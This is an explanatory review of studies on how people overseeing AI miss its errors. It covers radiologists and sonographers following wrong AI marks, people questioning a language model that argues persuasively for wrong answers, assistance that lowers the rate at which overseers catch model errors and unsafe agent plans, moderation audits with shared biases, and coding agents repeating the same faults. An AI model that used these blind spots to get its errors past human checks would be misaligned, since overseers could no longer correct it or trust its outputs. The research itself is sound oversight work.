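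The program also failed far more often than the readers had reason to expect. All 20 readers in the aided group had used it in the earlier trial, where it missed about 30% of the cancers, and nobody warned them that it would miss two-thirds this time. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire, four thought the program had missed the same share of cancers as before, and five said its marks had been more useful. The experiment is therefore a better guide to what readers do when the program fails than to how many cancers they would miss in a clinic.

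*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes a study that tracked the eye movements of ten readers from Britain's National Health Service as they read 60 examinations with and without AI. On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. Their gaze changed only when the AI's output was wrong, which suggests that these errors affect how people search an image. The same ten people read the cases both ways, so differences between groups can't explain the drop. But the study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

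### Advice that researchers made up

Sánchez also reviews a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that involved no working AI. Its 27 radiologists believed that a new AI system was suggesting a BI-RADS category for each mammogram, which is a standard rating of how suspicious the image looks. In fact, the researchers had made up the suggestions. The first ten were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The radiologists chose the correct category this often:

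| Radiologists' experience | When the suggestion was right | When the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

A real program's errors tend to fall on hard cases, but invented errors don't have to, so shared difficulty should explain less of this drop. However, the figures compare the radiologists' results with right and wrong suggestions, and there is no figure for reading unaided. If the right suggestions helped, the drop overstates how much the wrong ones hurt. Also, choosing the wrong category doesn't always mean missing a cancer, because neighbouring categories can lead to the same follow-up.

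Experience gave some protection here, whereas in the British trial the most skilled readers' performance seemed to fall the most when they saw the program's marks. Both findings could be true. Skilled readers may be better at rejecting a wrong suggestion, but their performance can also fall further, because without the program they would have found difficult cancers that other readers miss either way.

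People also follow wrong advice from other people. In another experiment that Sánchez describes, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI or from a human expert. Much of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be ordinary deference to advice. If so, a second human reader who sees the first reader's verdict could be misled in the same way.

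Training in AI doesn't necessarily protect reviewers from the machine's errors. One trial tested 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. They could consult a language model's advice on six cases. One group's advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases, and that group reasoned less accurately than the group whose advice had no added errors. The trial included no untrained physicians, so the course may still have reduced the harm.

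### Fetal ultrasound: large gains and repeated errors

People can repeat many of a machine's mistakes and still do much better with it overall. In *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study* (Morisset, Logé-Munerel and colleagues, 2026), 13 American physicians looked for eight kinds of abnormality in 750 still images. They read every image once alone and once with an AI program, at least four weeks apart. With the program, the share of abnormalities they missed fell from 46% to 12%, and their false alarm rate fell from 19% to 12%. Their time per image also fell, from 40 seconds to 23.

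The program's answer differed from the reference standard in 12% of cases. The physicians agreed with the program in 70% of the cases where it had missed an abnormality and 76% of those where it had raised a false alarm.

Morisset and colleagues see the physicians' catching 30% of the AI's misses as a sign that people and AI work well together. But they don't report how often the physicians missed those same abnormalities when working alone. If the abnormalities were of average difficulty, the physicians would have missed about 46% of them unaided, compared with 70% when they used the program, and the program's influence would account for the 24-point difference. If the abnormalities were hard for people too, the physicians could have missed 70% or more unaided, and the program would have done no harm. The researchers could answer this with data they already have, because every physician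 read every image with and without the program.

The false alarms are stronger evidence of influence. Physicians working alone gave false alarms about 19% of the time. For that rate to reach 76% without any influence from the program, the images that triggered its false alarms would have to be four times as likely as usual to mislead people.

The physicians also agreed with each other more when they used the program, with a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect rising from 0.26 to 0.72. Much of the increase must come from their being right more often. But it also means that when the program is wrong, a second physician who uses it may be a weaker check than one who works without it.

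The average gain may be smaller in ordinary practice, because physicians normally see moving images and whole examinations, which make abnormalities easier to find unaided. Some of the researchers work for Sonio, which makes the program.

### A better AI that did not improve radiologists

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, recruited 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays of past patients from Stanford's healthcare system. They saw an X-ray either alone, with an AI's predictions, with the patient's clinical history (such as the referring doctor's notes and laboratory results), or with both. The AI had learned only from X-rays, so only the radiologists could use the clinical history.

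The AI gave a probability that each condition was present. The radiologists gave their own probabilities and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The main results cover two broad findings: cloudy areas in the lungs and abnormalities of the heart and central chest. "Accuracy" here means agreement with five chest specialists, who set the reference standard after seeing both the X-ray and the clinical history.

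Most of the radiologists (159) read different patients in each condition. Another 33 read the same 60 patients in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient. The remaining 35 read 50 patients first without the AI and then with it. The repeated readings let the researchers compare each radiologist's judgement of the same patient with and without the AI.

The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved the radiologists' probability estimates about 18% closer to the AI's but, on average, did not make them more accurate. The clinical history reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%, so they had useful information that the AI lacked. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that optimally combining a radiologist's judgement with the AI's prediction would have been more accurate than 86% of the radiologists.

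The AI's predictions had no average effect because gains and losses cancelled out. When the AI was confident that a condition was absent, its prediction made radiologists more accurate. When it was unsure and gave a probability nearer the middle of the range, they made more wrong decisions than with no prediction. The AI also improved the decisions of radiologists who had been unsure on their own and worsened those of radiologists who had been confident that the condition was absent.

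Trying harder doesn't seem to solve the problem. Some of the radiologists could earn a bonus for accuracy, but the bonus made no significant difference. AI Frontiers likewise reports that the nurses in the intensive-care experiment didn't reliably recognise when the AI's predictions were wrong, and that this wasn't due to a lack of effort.

### How people can underweight a machine and still be misled

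Agarwal and colleagues used the repeated readings to estimate how much weight radiologists gave to the AI and to their own judgement. In simplified form, their model is:

log-odds with the AI = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × (log-odds without the AI)

The log-odds of a probability p is the logarithm of p/(1 − p). The evidence from the AI is the amount by which its answer should change the log-odds. Someone who weighs everything correctly has b and d both equal to 1. The radiologists had a b of 0.26 and a d of 0.88, so they gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of the correct weight. This is the opposite of automation bias, and Agarwal and colleagues call it automation neglect.

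The radiologists also showed correlation neglect. They and the AI had looked at the same X-ray, but a model in which they treat the AI's answer as entirely separate evidence fitted the data much better than models in which they allow for the overlap.

A made-up example shows how the two mistakes interact. Suppose that 10% of patients have a certain condition and that the AI's probabilities are accurate. A radiologist notices a faint shadow and puts the probability at 30%. The AI has detected only the same shadow, so it also gives 30%. Its answer adds no information, so the radiologist should stay at 30%. Treating it as separate evidence and giving it full weight would raise the radiologist's estimate to 62%. With the weights that Agarwal and colleagues estimated, it would rise to 40%. Underweighting the AI therefore reduces the error from counting the shadow twice but doesn't remove it. A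 radiologist who orders a follow-up for anything above 35% would still order an extra one after seeing the AI's answer.

Now suppose the radiologist's own reading reveals nothing either way, which leaves them at 10%. The AI detects something they can't see and gives 80%. All of its evidence is new this time, so they should go to 80%, but the same weights take them only to 27%. These weights make the radiologist move too far when the AI's evidence repeats what they already know, and not nearly far enough when it is new.

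So telling people to trust an AI more, or less, can't fix both mistakes. More trust would move the radiologist toward the right answer in the second case but away from it in the first. The radiologist needs to know which part of the AI's answer is new, and can't tell that from a single probability.

Correlation neglect can move people in the wrong direction. A prediction of 20% is high for an average patient, but it may be reassuring about an X-ray that looks alarming. Where the model implied that radiologists had moved the wrong way, seeing the AI's prediction raised their average error by about 4 percentage points. Where it implied that they had moved the right way but not too far, their error fell by nearly 10 points.

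Other studies have also found people making too little use of an AI's answer. Krass (2025), in *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings*, interviewed Alex Moehring, one of the researchers on the X-ray study, about a similar experiment with fact-checkers. The fact-checkers sometimes overruled an AI that gave a statement a 95% chance of being true, and they did worse than the AI alone when its confidence was very high. Moehring thinks this was mainly because they were overconfident in their own information, whereas the radiologists undervalued the AI. Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 physicians worked through diagnostic cases. The median score was 76% for those with access to the language model GPT-4 and 74% for those without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

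These results seem to conflict with the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which radiologists followed wrong suggestions most of the time. The form of the advice may explain some of the difference. Dratsch's radiologists saw a single recommended category, which is easier to adopt outright than a probability, and the system had just been right ten times in a row. The weights in the X-ray study are also averages over radiologists who varied widely, about 48% of whom became more accurate with the AI.

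### Deciding who should judge each case

The AI's predictions made radiologists worse on the cases where the AI was uncertain. If radiologists used the predictions correctly, a hospital could save their time by letting the AI decide the cases on which it was confident and showing them its predictions on the rest. Agarwal and colleagues worked out the best way to divide the cases, weighing the harm from wrong decisions against the cost of radiologists' time. They found that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who can't see its prediction, and few to a radiologist who can.

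An X-ray that leaves the AI unsure may be just as unclear to a radiologist, so this arrangement doesn't remove the difficulties they share. The radiologist also doesn't see the cases that the AI decides alone, so nobody notices if the AI is confident and wrong. The savings may justify that risk for a common and minor condition, but it would be harder to justify where a single missed case can be disastrous.

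Dividing cases this way only works if the AI's confidence is a good guide to when it is wrong. This is harder with language models, which can also give persuasive reasons for a wrong answer.

### Questioning a language model

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people could catch a language model's mistakes by questioning it. The title refers to the tendency to favour information that fits one's existing beliefs. The researchers recruited 192 people online and told them the model was right most of the time but not always. Each person answered four two-option questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They made a guess, questioned the model for as long as they liked and then gave a final answer. The researchers had chosen the questions so that the model answered exactly three of each person's four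 correctly.

People were right 55% of the time before talking to the model and 71% afterwards. The model alone scored 75%, so they would have done better by always accepting its answer.

Each of the 192 people had one question that the model had answered wrongly. They got 72 of these questions right, so their conditional miss rate was 63%. If their first guesses on these questions were as good as their first guesses overall, they had missed only about 45% before the conversation. They ended up answering 71% of all questions correctly, so they must also have got about 100 questions wrong that the model had answered correctly, which is more than the 72 model errors they corrected.

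Even the 72 corrections overstate how well questioning worked. Recchia and colleagues read those conversations and found that in 20 of them the model had argued for the right answer during the chat, despite getting the question wrong beforehand. In another 12, the person had apparently chosen the right answer by mistake, used an outside source, known the answer already or learned nothing useful. In the remaining 40, about a fifth of the model's errors, people got the model to contradict itself or pieced together the right answer from what it told them.

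Half the participants read the model's arguments for both possible answers before the conversation started. They caught more of its errors than the other half did, but they weren't significantly more accurate overall. In a second experiment, people could check a model's long answers by searching online, and some also got guidance from the model on how to do so. Both groups became more confident in the model's answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong.

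In a more encouraging earlier experiment, Bowman and colleagues (2022) found that people who talked to a model did better than people alone or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, people were less likely to be right when the conversation went beyond one turn. Harder questions may have led to longer conversations, but the pattern also fits a strategy in which people answer the questions they know and accept the model's answer on the rest. That strategy works only while people know things the model doesn't, and it can't catch an error on a question neither can answer.

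### Help that hides the model's errors

Shi and colleagues tested AI assistance on a much wider range of oversight tasks, with 416 people giving more than 35,000 judgements. Some worked alone. Others saw up to three possible answers from Sonnet, each with a short reason, in random order and with no sign of which one the model preferred. In another form of help, Google's Gemini split the question into smaller ones, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the person. The researchers combined the answers of three people by vote and compared them with each model's own answers:

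| | Right on all questions | Right when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Without help, compared with Sonnet | 62.5% | 36.7% |
| With possible answers from Sonnet | 61.7% | 20.6% |
| Without help, compared with Gemini | 62.5% | 36.2% |
| With smaller questions from Gemini | 64.5% | 21.8% |

Overall accuracy barely changed, but the conditional miss rate rose from about 63% to 79% for Sonnet and from 64% to 78% for Gemini. Sonnet's help made people 7.3 points more accurate on the 65.3% of questions it got right, which added 4.8 points to their overall score. It made them 16.1 points less accurate on the other 34.7%, which subtracted 5.6 points. Of Sonnet's roughly 1,370 errors, people would have corrected about 500 working alone and about 280 with its help. A developer who measured only overall accuracy would conclude that the help had made almost no difference.

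Even when the right answer was listed, people often chose a wrong one. When Sonnet's top-ranked answer was wrong but one of the alternatives was right, only 11% of people who picked a listed answer chose the right one on a test of spotting lies by AI models, and only 16% did on a test of judging which of two replies a person had preferred. They didn't know which answer Sonnet had ranked first, so they weren't deferring to its ranking. The wrong answers may have looked more convincing. Gemini's help was supposed to leave people the parts where its confidence was low, but on a test of cultural knowledge it filled in 96% of the smaller questions, so people mostly reviewed its work.

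On one set of detailed plans for AI agents, the help also made people less accurate about unsafe plans and more accurate about safe ones. People working alone correctly judged 89.7% of the unsafe plans, compared with 81.2% with Sonnet's help and 84.9% with Gemini's.

The study can't show how much of the change came from the machine's influence. It recruited people for each condition separately, with no record of random assignment. It also counted errors in each model's recorded answers, which could differ from the advice people saw. On two of the eight tests, the recorded answers came from models that could search the web, while the models giving advice could not. On one of these, a test of factual questions, Sonnet's help reduced accuracy by 26 points, and weaker advice could be part of the reason. Still, two quite different kinds of help, from two companies' models, had a similar effect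 on how many errors people caught.

Advice can also stop people from admitting that they are unsure. *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* (Constantin, 2026) reports an experiment in which access to AI advice cut the share of "I don't know" answers from 44% to 3%, while accuracy fell from 27% to 9%. An overseer who is wrong but doesn't admit to being unsure is less likely to pass the case to someone else who could catch the mistake.

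One alternative is to let people judge alone and then choose between their answer and the model's. Unaided people or Sonnet, or both, were right on 78.0% of the questions, so choosing perfectly between them would add 12.7 points to Sonnet's own score. Both were wrong on the other 22%, so no way of choosing between them would have given the right answer. Shi and colleagues tried various rules for choosing, most of them based on how confident the person and the model were, in 260 combinations of tests, models and confidence measures. On average, the best rule for each combination still scored 0.3 points lower than always using whichever source was better overall.

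## Audits of content moderation

In mammography, it is hard to tell whether people and AI miss the same cancers because of shared training or because those cancers are hard to see. Shared training is easier to look for in content moderation, because some of the human labels that classifiers learn from are public and researchers can check them for mistakes.

### How one misreading enters twice

A platform starts with a written policy that defines, for example, hate speech. Annotators label sample posts under the policy, and the platform trains a classifier to predict their labels. A platform that uses a language model can instead put the policy in the model's prompt and use the labels mainly for testing. The system then scores new posts and removes some. Human moderators review a fraction of its decisions, and auditors label a sample to estimate how often the system is right.

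In the earlier example, a classifier learns from people to treat a piece of regional slang as an insult. If nine in ten annotators misread the slang and the moderators come from a similar pool, each moderator has a 90% chance of approving a wrongful removal. If three auditors from the same pool then vote on each post, the majority will misread the slang even more often, 97% of the time, and the platform will count nearly all of these removals as correct.

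A language model prompted with the moderation policy can still make the same mistakes as the people who check its work. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026) point out in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, a theoretical paper from Meta, that the people who measure a moderation system's quality share its rulebook and tools. If the rulebook lists a word as a slur and doesn't mention friendly uses, the model and the moderators may both apply the rule too literally.

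### Dialect bias in labels and classifiers

The best-known evidence concerns African American English. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) examined two large sets of tweets that crowd workers had labelled. They used vocabulary to estimate how likely each tweet was to be in the dialect. Tweets with more signs of the dialect were more likely to be labelled "offensive" in one set (correlation 0.42) and "abusive" in the other (0.35).

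They then trained a classifier on each set and compared its errors on the dialect with its errors on tweets in white-aligned English:

| Classifier's error | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly called offensive (first set) | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Wrongly called abusive (second set) | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| Abuse, hate or spam wrongly passed as normal (second set) | 4.2% | 30.5% |

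One classifier's overall accuracy hid how often it wrongly flagged tweets in African American English as offensive. It was right on 94.3% of the tweets in that dialect and 87.5% of the others, but it flagged 46.3% of the dialect tweets that annotators had considered inoffensive. For both the 94.3% and the 46.3% to be true, annotators must have labelled at least 87% of the dialect tweets offensive, so a classifier that called nearly all of them offensive would usually match the labels. The tweets weren't typical, because the people who collected them had started from a list of hate speech terms.

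The 46.3% figure covers errors on tweets that annotators had not labelled offensive, so a moderator from the same pool as the annotators would probably catch many of them. It doesn't measure the mistakes that the classifier and the moderator would both make. Those would be among the tweets that annotators had wrongly labelled offensive, where the study counts the classifier's agreement as a success.

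An experiment in "The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection" suggests that human raters mistake some African American English for offensive language. Crowd workers rated a sample of 1,351 tweets, and a separate group rated them after being told each tweet's likely dialect. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average rating of how offensive the African American English tweets could be to anyone fell from 0.55 to 0.44. Three-quarters of the workers described themselves as white, and some may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced, so the drop doesn't show how many mistakes were corrected. But it suggests that moderators who know the dialect would judge some posts differently.

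The pattern extends beyond those two sets of tweets. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, found it in classifiers trained on five sets. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, found that toxic-bert, a widely used classifier, scored African American English as 1.8 times as toxic as standard American English on average. Hiring experts to label posts may not help, because *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) reports that experts and crowd workers are prone to similar biases.

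Annotators and classifiers can also overlook the same abuse. A review, *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), describes research which found that annotators with stronger racist beliefs called anti-Black language toxic less often. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) reports that Google's Perspective moderation tool scored such language more like those annotators than like other people.

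### Do language models do better?

*Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested eight language models, four of them built for moderation, on 300 posts containing one of three slurs. Members of the targeted groups sometimes reclaim these words, using them among themselves with pride or affection. At least five people from the relevant community judged whether each post used the slur in a reclaimed or derogatory way. Across all three slurs, the models' agreement with the community's majority ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was lowest for the slur reclaimed in Black communities, on which nearly every model scored below zero. One moderation model, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed post, but its developers built it to screen conversations with chatbots.

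These results may exaggerate how badly current models would do. The models tested included GPT-4o and Llama 3, which newer models have long since surpassed. The annotators also had to assume that each post's author belonged to the community, so a model that didn't assume this could disagree with them without misreading the post.

Adding definitions to the prompt helped some models and hurt others. When Chance and Chang told Google's ShieldGemma that reclaimed language was allowed, its average estimated probability of a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts and by 0.06 for derogatory ones. This reduced false alarms but risked missing more real abuse.

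Language models don't seem to side consistently with majority groups. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) compared models' labels with those of annotators of different races, genders and levels of education. The differences between groups were small and varied by dataset. The model, the prompt and how much people disagreed about an item predicted agreement better than the annotators' demographics did. The failures on reclaimed slurs may therefore be specific to certain kinds of language.

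Chance and Chang compared the models with community members, not with the moderators who would oversee them. If ordinary moderators had judged the same 300 posts, Chance and Chang could have counted how many of the models' errors the moderators shared.

### Coded abuse and unfamiliar languages

Some abuse avoids slurs and relies on stereotypes, irony or code words. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested five commercial moderation services with about five million queries. All five let through too much of this implicit abuse, especially against LGBTQIA+ people, and all wrongly flagged reclaimed slurs and posts that argued against hate speech. The services often treated the name of a group, such as "black", as a sign of hate, so they had less evidence for flagging an insult that named no group. Human moderators who don't know the code words may also miss the abuse,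 but the audit didn't test them.

*Decoding Islamophobic Discourse* (2025) found that language models recognised several semi-coded insults for Muslims, but suggested that they would do worse with ordinary names that become insulting only in context. Its prompt was specifically about hatred of Muslims, and a system scanning all posts wouldn't have that hint.

People who moderate a language they don't speak face similar problems. In *LLM-C3MOD*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2025) asked two students, one from Indonesia and one from Germany, to judge translated Korean comments. The students marked a call to "root out" pro-Japanese collaborators as offensive, not knowing that Koreans widely condemn people who helped Japan's colonial rulers.

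Park and colleagues had three copies of GPT-4o judge 171 Korean comments that depended on cultural knowledge. The copies agreed on 143 comments and were wrong on 31 of them. Within those 143, they were wrong on 13% of the comments that native Korean annotators had agreed about (14 of 105) and 45% of those that had divided the annotators (17 of 38). This pattern would appear if the same comments were hard for both people and the model, but some of the disputed comments may have had no clear right answer.

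GPT-4o also searched the web and wrote notes explaining each comment's cultural references. In a test with three people and 12 comments, these notes raised the people's accuracy from 22% to 61%. But the people and the models read the same notes, so an error in a note could mislead both.

Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, come closer to comparing human and machine errors on the same posts. They trained some classifiers on crowd workers' labels of German TikTok comments and others on language models' labels, then tested how well they all detected hostility towards immigrants. Both kinds wrongly flagged comments about border control, though the test included only about 11 such comments. Classifiers trained on GPT-5.2's labels had a similar balance of false positives and false negatives to those trained on human labels, but this doesn't show that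 they misclassified the same comments.

GPT-5.2 labelled almost 26,000 comments for $28, while 3,800 human labels cost $316, and the classifiers trained on the larger GPT-5.2 set did better. Platforms therefore have a strong reason to switch to labels from language models. A classifier trained on those labels might share fewer mistakes with human moderators, unless the language model had learned the same misreadings from human writing. *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (2026) describes bias in language models' labels as largely unexplored for languages such as Bangla.

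### When the majority decides what is true

Moderation researchers have no definitive test like a biopsy and usually treat the annotators' majority vote as the truth, so a mistake that most annotators make is recorded as the correct answer. In the German study, the same six crowd workers supplied both the human training labels and the reference standard. An expert who relabelled 120 of the test comments agreed with the workers' majority on 88.3%, and on 96.3% of those where the workers had been unanimous. If the expert was right, the workers were sometimes wrong even when they all agreed.

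As in the embolism study, comparing people's labels with a model's reveals disagreements but not shared mistakes. In *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), a language model found hate in 748 texts that people had labelled harmless, and none in 270 that people had labelled hateful.

Majority voting also hides how divided annotators were. Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, developed a way to compare a classifier with individual annotators. The method first separates real differences of opinion from slips. Some annotators had labelled the same comment twice. If p is the probability that a label differs from the annotator's usual judgement, annotators contradict themselves when exactly one of their two labels is a slip. The rate of self-contradiction, r, is therefore 2p(1 − p), which gives:

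p = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2

Suppose six of ten annotators call a comment toxic. On comments with that split, annotators contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, so p is about 0.176. Random slips push a vote closer to an even split, so the method corrects for them:

share who really consider it toxic = (0.60 − 0.176) / (1 − 2 × 0.176) = 0.65

When a classifier labels a comment toxic and 65% of annotators agree, a majority-vote test scores the label as fully correct. Gordon and colleagues instead count it as correct for those 65% and wrong for the other 35%.

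They applied the method to a set of 1.8 million online comments. One of their measures, ROC AUC, is the chance that a classifier gives a toxic comment a higher score than a harmless one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect:

| | Tested against majority vote | Tested against individual annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Existing classifier, ROC AUC | 0.973 | 0.726 |
| Existing classifier, share of toxic labels matched | 82.7% | 49.9% |
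| Perfect predictor of the majority, ROC AUC | 1.000 | 0.734 |

The existing classifier already scored close to the best that predicting the majority judgment could achieve, so most of its remaining errors came from disagreement among people. In deciding which meaning of a word a sentence used, a perfect predictor of the majority still scored 99.7% accuracy.

This correction shows that annotators disagree, but not which of them are right. If nine in ten annotators consistently misread a post in a dialect as toxic, a classifier that removes it will be scored as 90% right. *Jury Learning* (2022) lets a platform choose whose judgement counts. It predicts how each annotator would label a post, then bases the decision on a chosen mix of annotators, such as a jury with more women and Black people for cases of online harassment. The juries that practitioners chose changed 14% of classifications.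 The changed decisions weren't necessarily better, and no choice of jury can correct a blind spot that all the annotators share.

### Posts that no moderator sees

A hypothetical platform has a million posts, of which 10,000 are harmful. Its classifier flags 12,000 posts, and 8,000 of them are harmful. Moderators who review every flagged post can correct the 4,000 false alarms, but they never see the 2,000 harmful posts that the classifier missed, so their conditional miss rate on those posts is 100%, however skilled they are.

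The Korean system sent people only the 28 comments on which the three copies of GPT-4o disagreed, which cut human work by 84%. The system made 38 errors, 31 of them on comments that no person had reviewed. Using the models' disagreement to choose cases for review works only if the models don't all make the same mistake.

When moderators review only the posts a model flags, the damage depends on which way the model tends to err. *Safety-Flag* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged 85% of harmless content and missed 8% of harmful content, while OLMo-2-7B wrongly flagged 10% and missed 54%. Given enough time, the moderators could correct Llama's false alarms, but they would never see the harmful posts that OLMo missed.

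Auditors can look for missed posts by sampling those that the classifier left up. On the imaginary platform, a random sample of 5,000 would contain about ten harmful posts. If the auditors tended to overlook the same kinds of posts as the classifier and recognised only five, the platform would estimate about 1,000 misses instead of 2,000. It would conclude that it caught 89% of harmful posts, when it actually caught 80%.

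### What appeals and public data reveal

An appeal brings in someone from outside the system, a user who thinks the platform made a mistake. According to European Commission figures cited by Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, users contested about 165 million moderation decisions in the first two years of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The platforms reversed about 30% of them. That isn't the error rate for all decisions, because the people who appeal aren't a random sample.

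Appeals can still set a minimum for the share of removals that were wrong. In the paper's hypothetical example, a platform removes a million posts and reverses 47,000 of the removals on appeal. If all the reversals were justified, at least 4.7% of the removals were wrong. A platform that had promised an error rate of at most 3% would have broken its promise, even if a third of the reversals were mistakes. When few people appeal, the minimum is lower but still valid.

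User reports work similarly for missed posts. If user reports also led the platform to remove 140,000 posts it had first left up, it originally caught at most 87.7% of the harmful posts (1,000,000 out of 1,140,000).

A platform reverses a removal only if the second reviewer recognises the error. Successful appeals therefore count only the errors that human review caught, while rejected appeals include both correct removals and errors that the reviewer also missed. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison warn that if the classifier, the second reviewers and the auditors all misread the policy in the same way, reversals will fall and measured accuracy will rise.

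Independent bodies that settle disputes outside the platforms can reveal some of these errors. In the first half of 2025, they reviewed more than 1,800 disputes and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. These figures are the closest thing to a public count of wrong decisions that platforms stood by. But the caseload is tiny, users choose which disputes to bring, and a person rather than an AI system may have made the original decision.

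The Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish the accuracy of their automated moderation, but it doesn't specify what they should measure accuracy against. A platform could report the share of decisions it didn't reverse after a complaint. Rejecting more complaints would then improve its score.

The EU's public database covers only content that platforms acted on, so it leaves out harmful posts that they missed. *A Year of the DSA Transparency Database* (2025) says that each entry records whether the platform detected the content and made the decision automatically, but the entries can be unreliable. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) notes that X reported no automated decisions in the database, although its own transparency reports described some automation. *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026) adds that platforms omit many informative details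 that the database makes optional.

None of these audits or public records gives the conditional miss rate of moderators who oversee a classifier, and no published figure appears to exist. A platform could measure it by drawing a random sample of posts, both removed and left up, and asking its usual moderators to judge them without seeing the classifier's decisions. People who know the relevant dialects and languages would have to set the reference standard. A second group of moderators could judge the same posts with the classifier's decisions on screen, and comparing the two groups would show how those decisions influence moderators.

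## Experiments with programs, tests and code review

It can be impossible to establish that a moderator and a classifier were both wrong about a disputed post. Shared mistakes are easier to study in software, because researchers can run a program on as many inputs as they like and compare its output with the right answer. In the 1980s, John Knight and Nancy Leveson did this to find out whether separately written programs fail independently.

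### Twenty-seven programs, one specification

For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities write the same program from the same specification, without discussing it with each other. The program uses radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs and compared their output with that of a heavily tested reference program.

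The versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average version failed on about 700 of the million inputs. If their errors had been independent, two or more versions would have failed together on about 126 inputs at those failure rates. They failed together on 1,255, about ten times as many, and eight versions failed at once on two inputs.

About half of the 45 faults appeared in more than one version. Four students had compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which makes no difference in exact arithmetic but can change the answer when a computer rounds its numbers. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and other students forgot the 180-degree case when checking for this. This mistake made one version fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. Knight and Leveson blamed these faults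 on the students' incomplete understanding of geometry and computer arithmetic. They didn't think any of the shared faults came from unclear wording in the specification, since an earlier experiment had already exposed its problems.

### The dispute

The strongest criticism came from Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of running several versions of a program and comparing their outputs by vote, and from his former students. They argued that the programs were small class assignments, written without a prescribed method and barely tested. They also pointed to their own study at the University of California, Los Angeles, which had found only one pair of identical faults among the 82 removed before the programs were accepted.

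In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults was the wrong test, because two different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. The UCLA study had not reported how often its versions failed together. Its 64-page specification prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the programmers little room to differ.

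*An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991) is the best evidence against the critics. This NASA study of 20 programs from four universities also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently, and both Knight and one of the critics, John Kelly, were co-authors.

Knight and Leveson claimed only that engineers shouldn't calculate the benefits of using several versions by assuming that the versions fail independently, not that using several versions was useless. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, went further and argued that no experiment could justify the assumption for life-critical software. Aviation rules at the time allowed critical systems about one failure in a billion hours, which would take more than 100,000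 years to test.

### The same experiment with AI agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to AI coding agents. They used 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts produced a program that passed the 200 entry tests. More than half of those 48 programs then handled a million inputs without failing. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with an expected 115.

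One mistake caused at least 419 of those 429 joint failures. Two of the program's conditions test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many versions calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which isn't always the smallest circle that contains them. If the points are almost in a line, the circle through them is far larger than it needs to be. Agents from several companies made this mistake, and it appeared in all three languages.

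Ron and colleagues also tried every possible majority vote among three versions. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single version to 131 for a trio, which they consider strong evidence that voting is useful. But one bad program caused more than half of the single-version failures, and without it the single-version average would have been 173. Voting works well when only one version is wrong, but it doesn't help when two of the three share the circle mistake, and some trios still failed on 419 inputs.

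The agents also made an error much like the students' cosine mistake. Some versions compared an angle with a limit in a way that was correct in exact arithmetic but sometimes gave the wrong answer after rounding. Ron and colleagues blame an ambiguity in the specification, whereas Knight and Leveson blamed the students. Running the students' and agents' programs on the same inputs would show how often people and AI fail together on this task.

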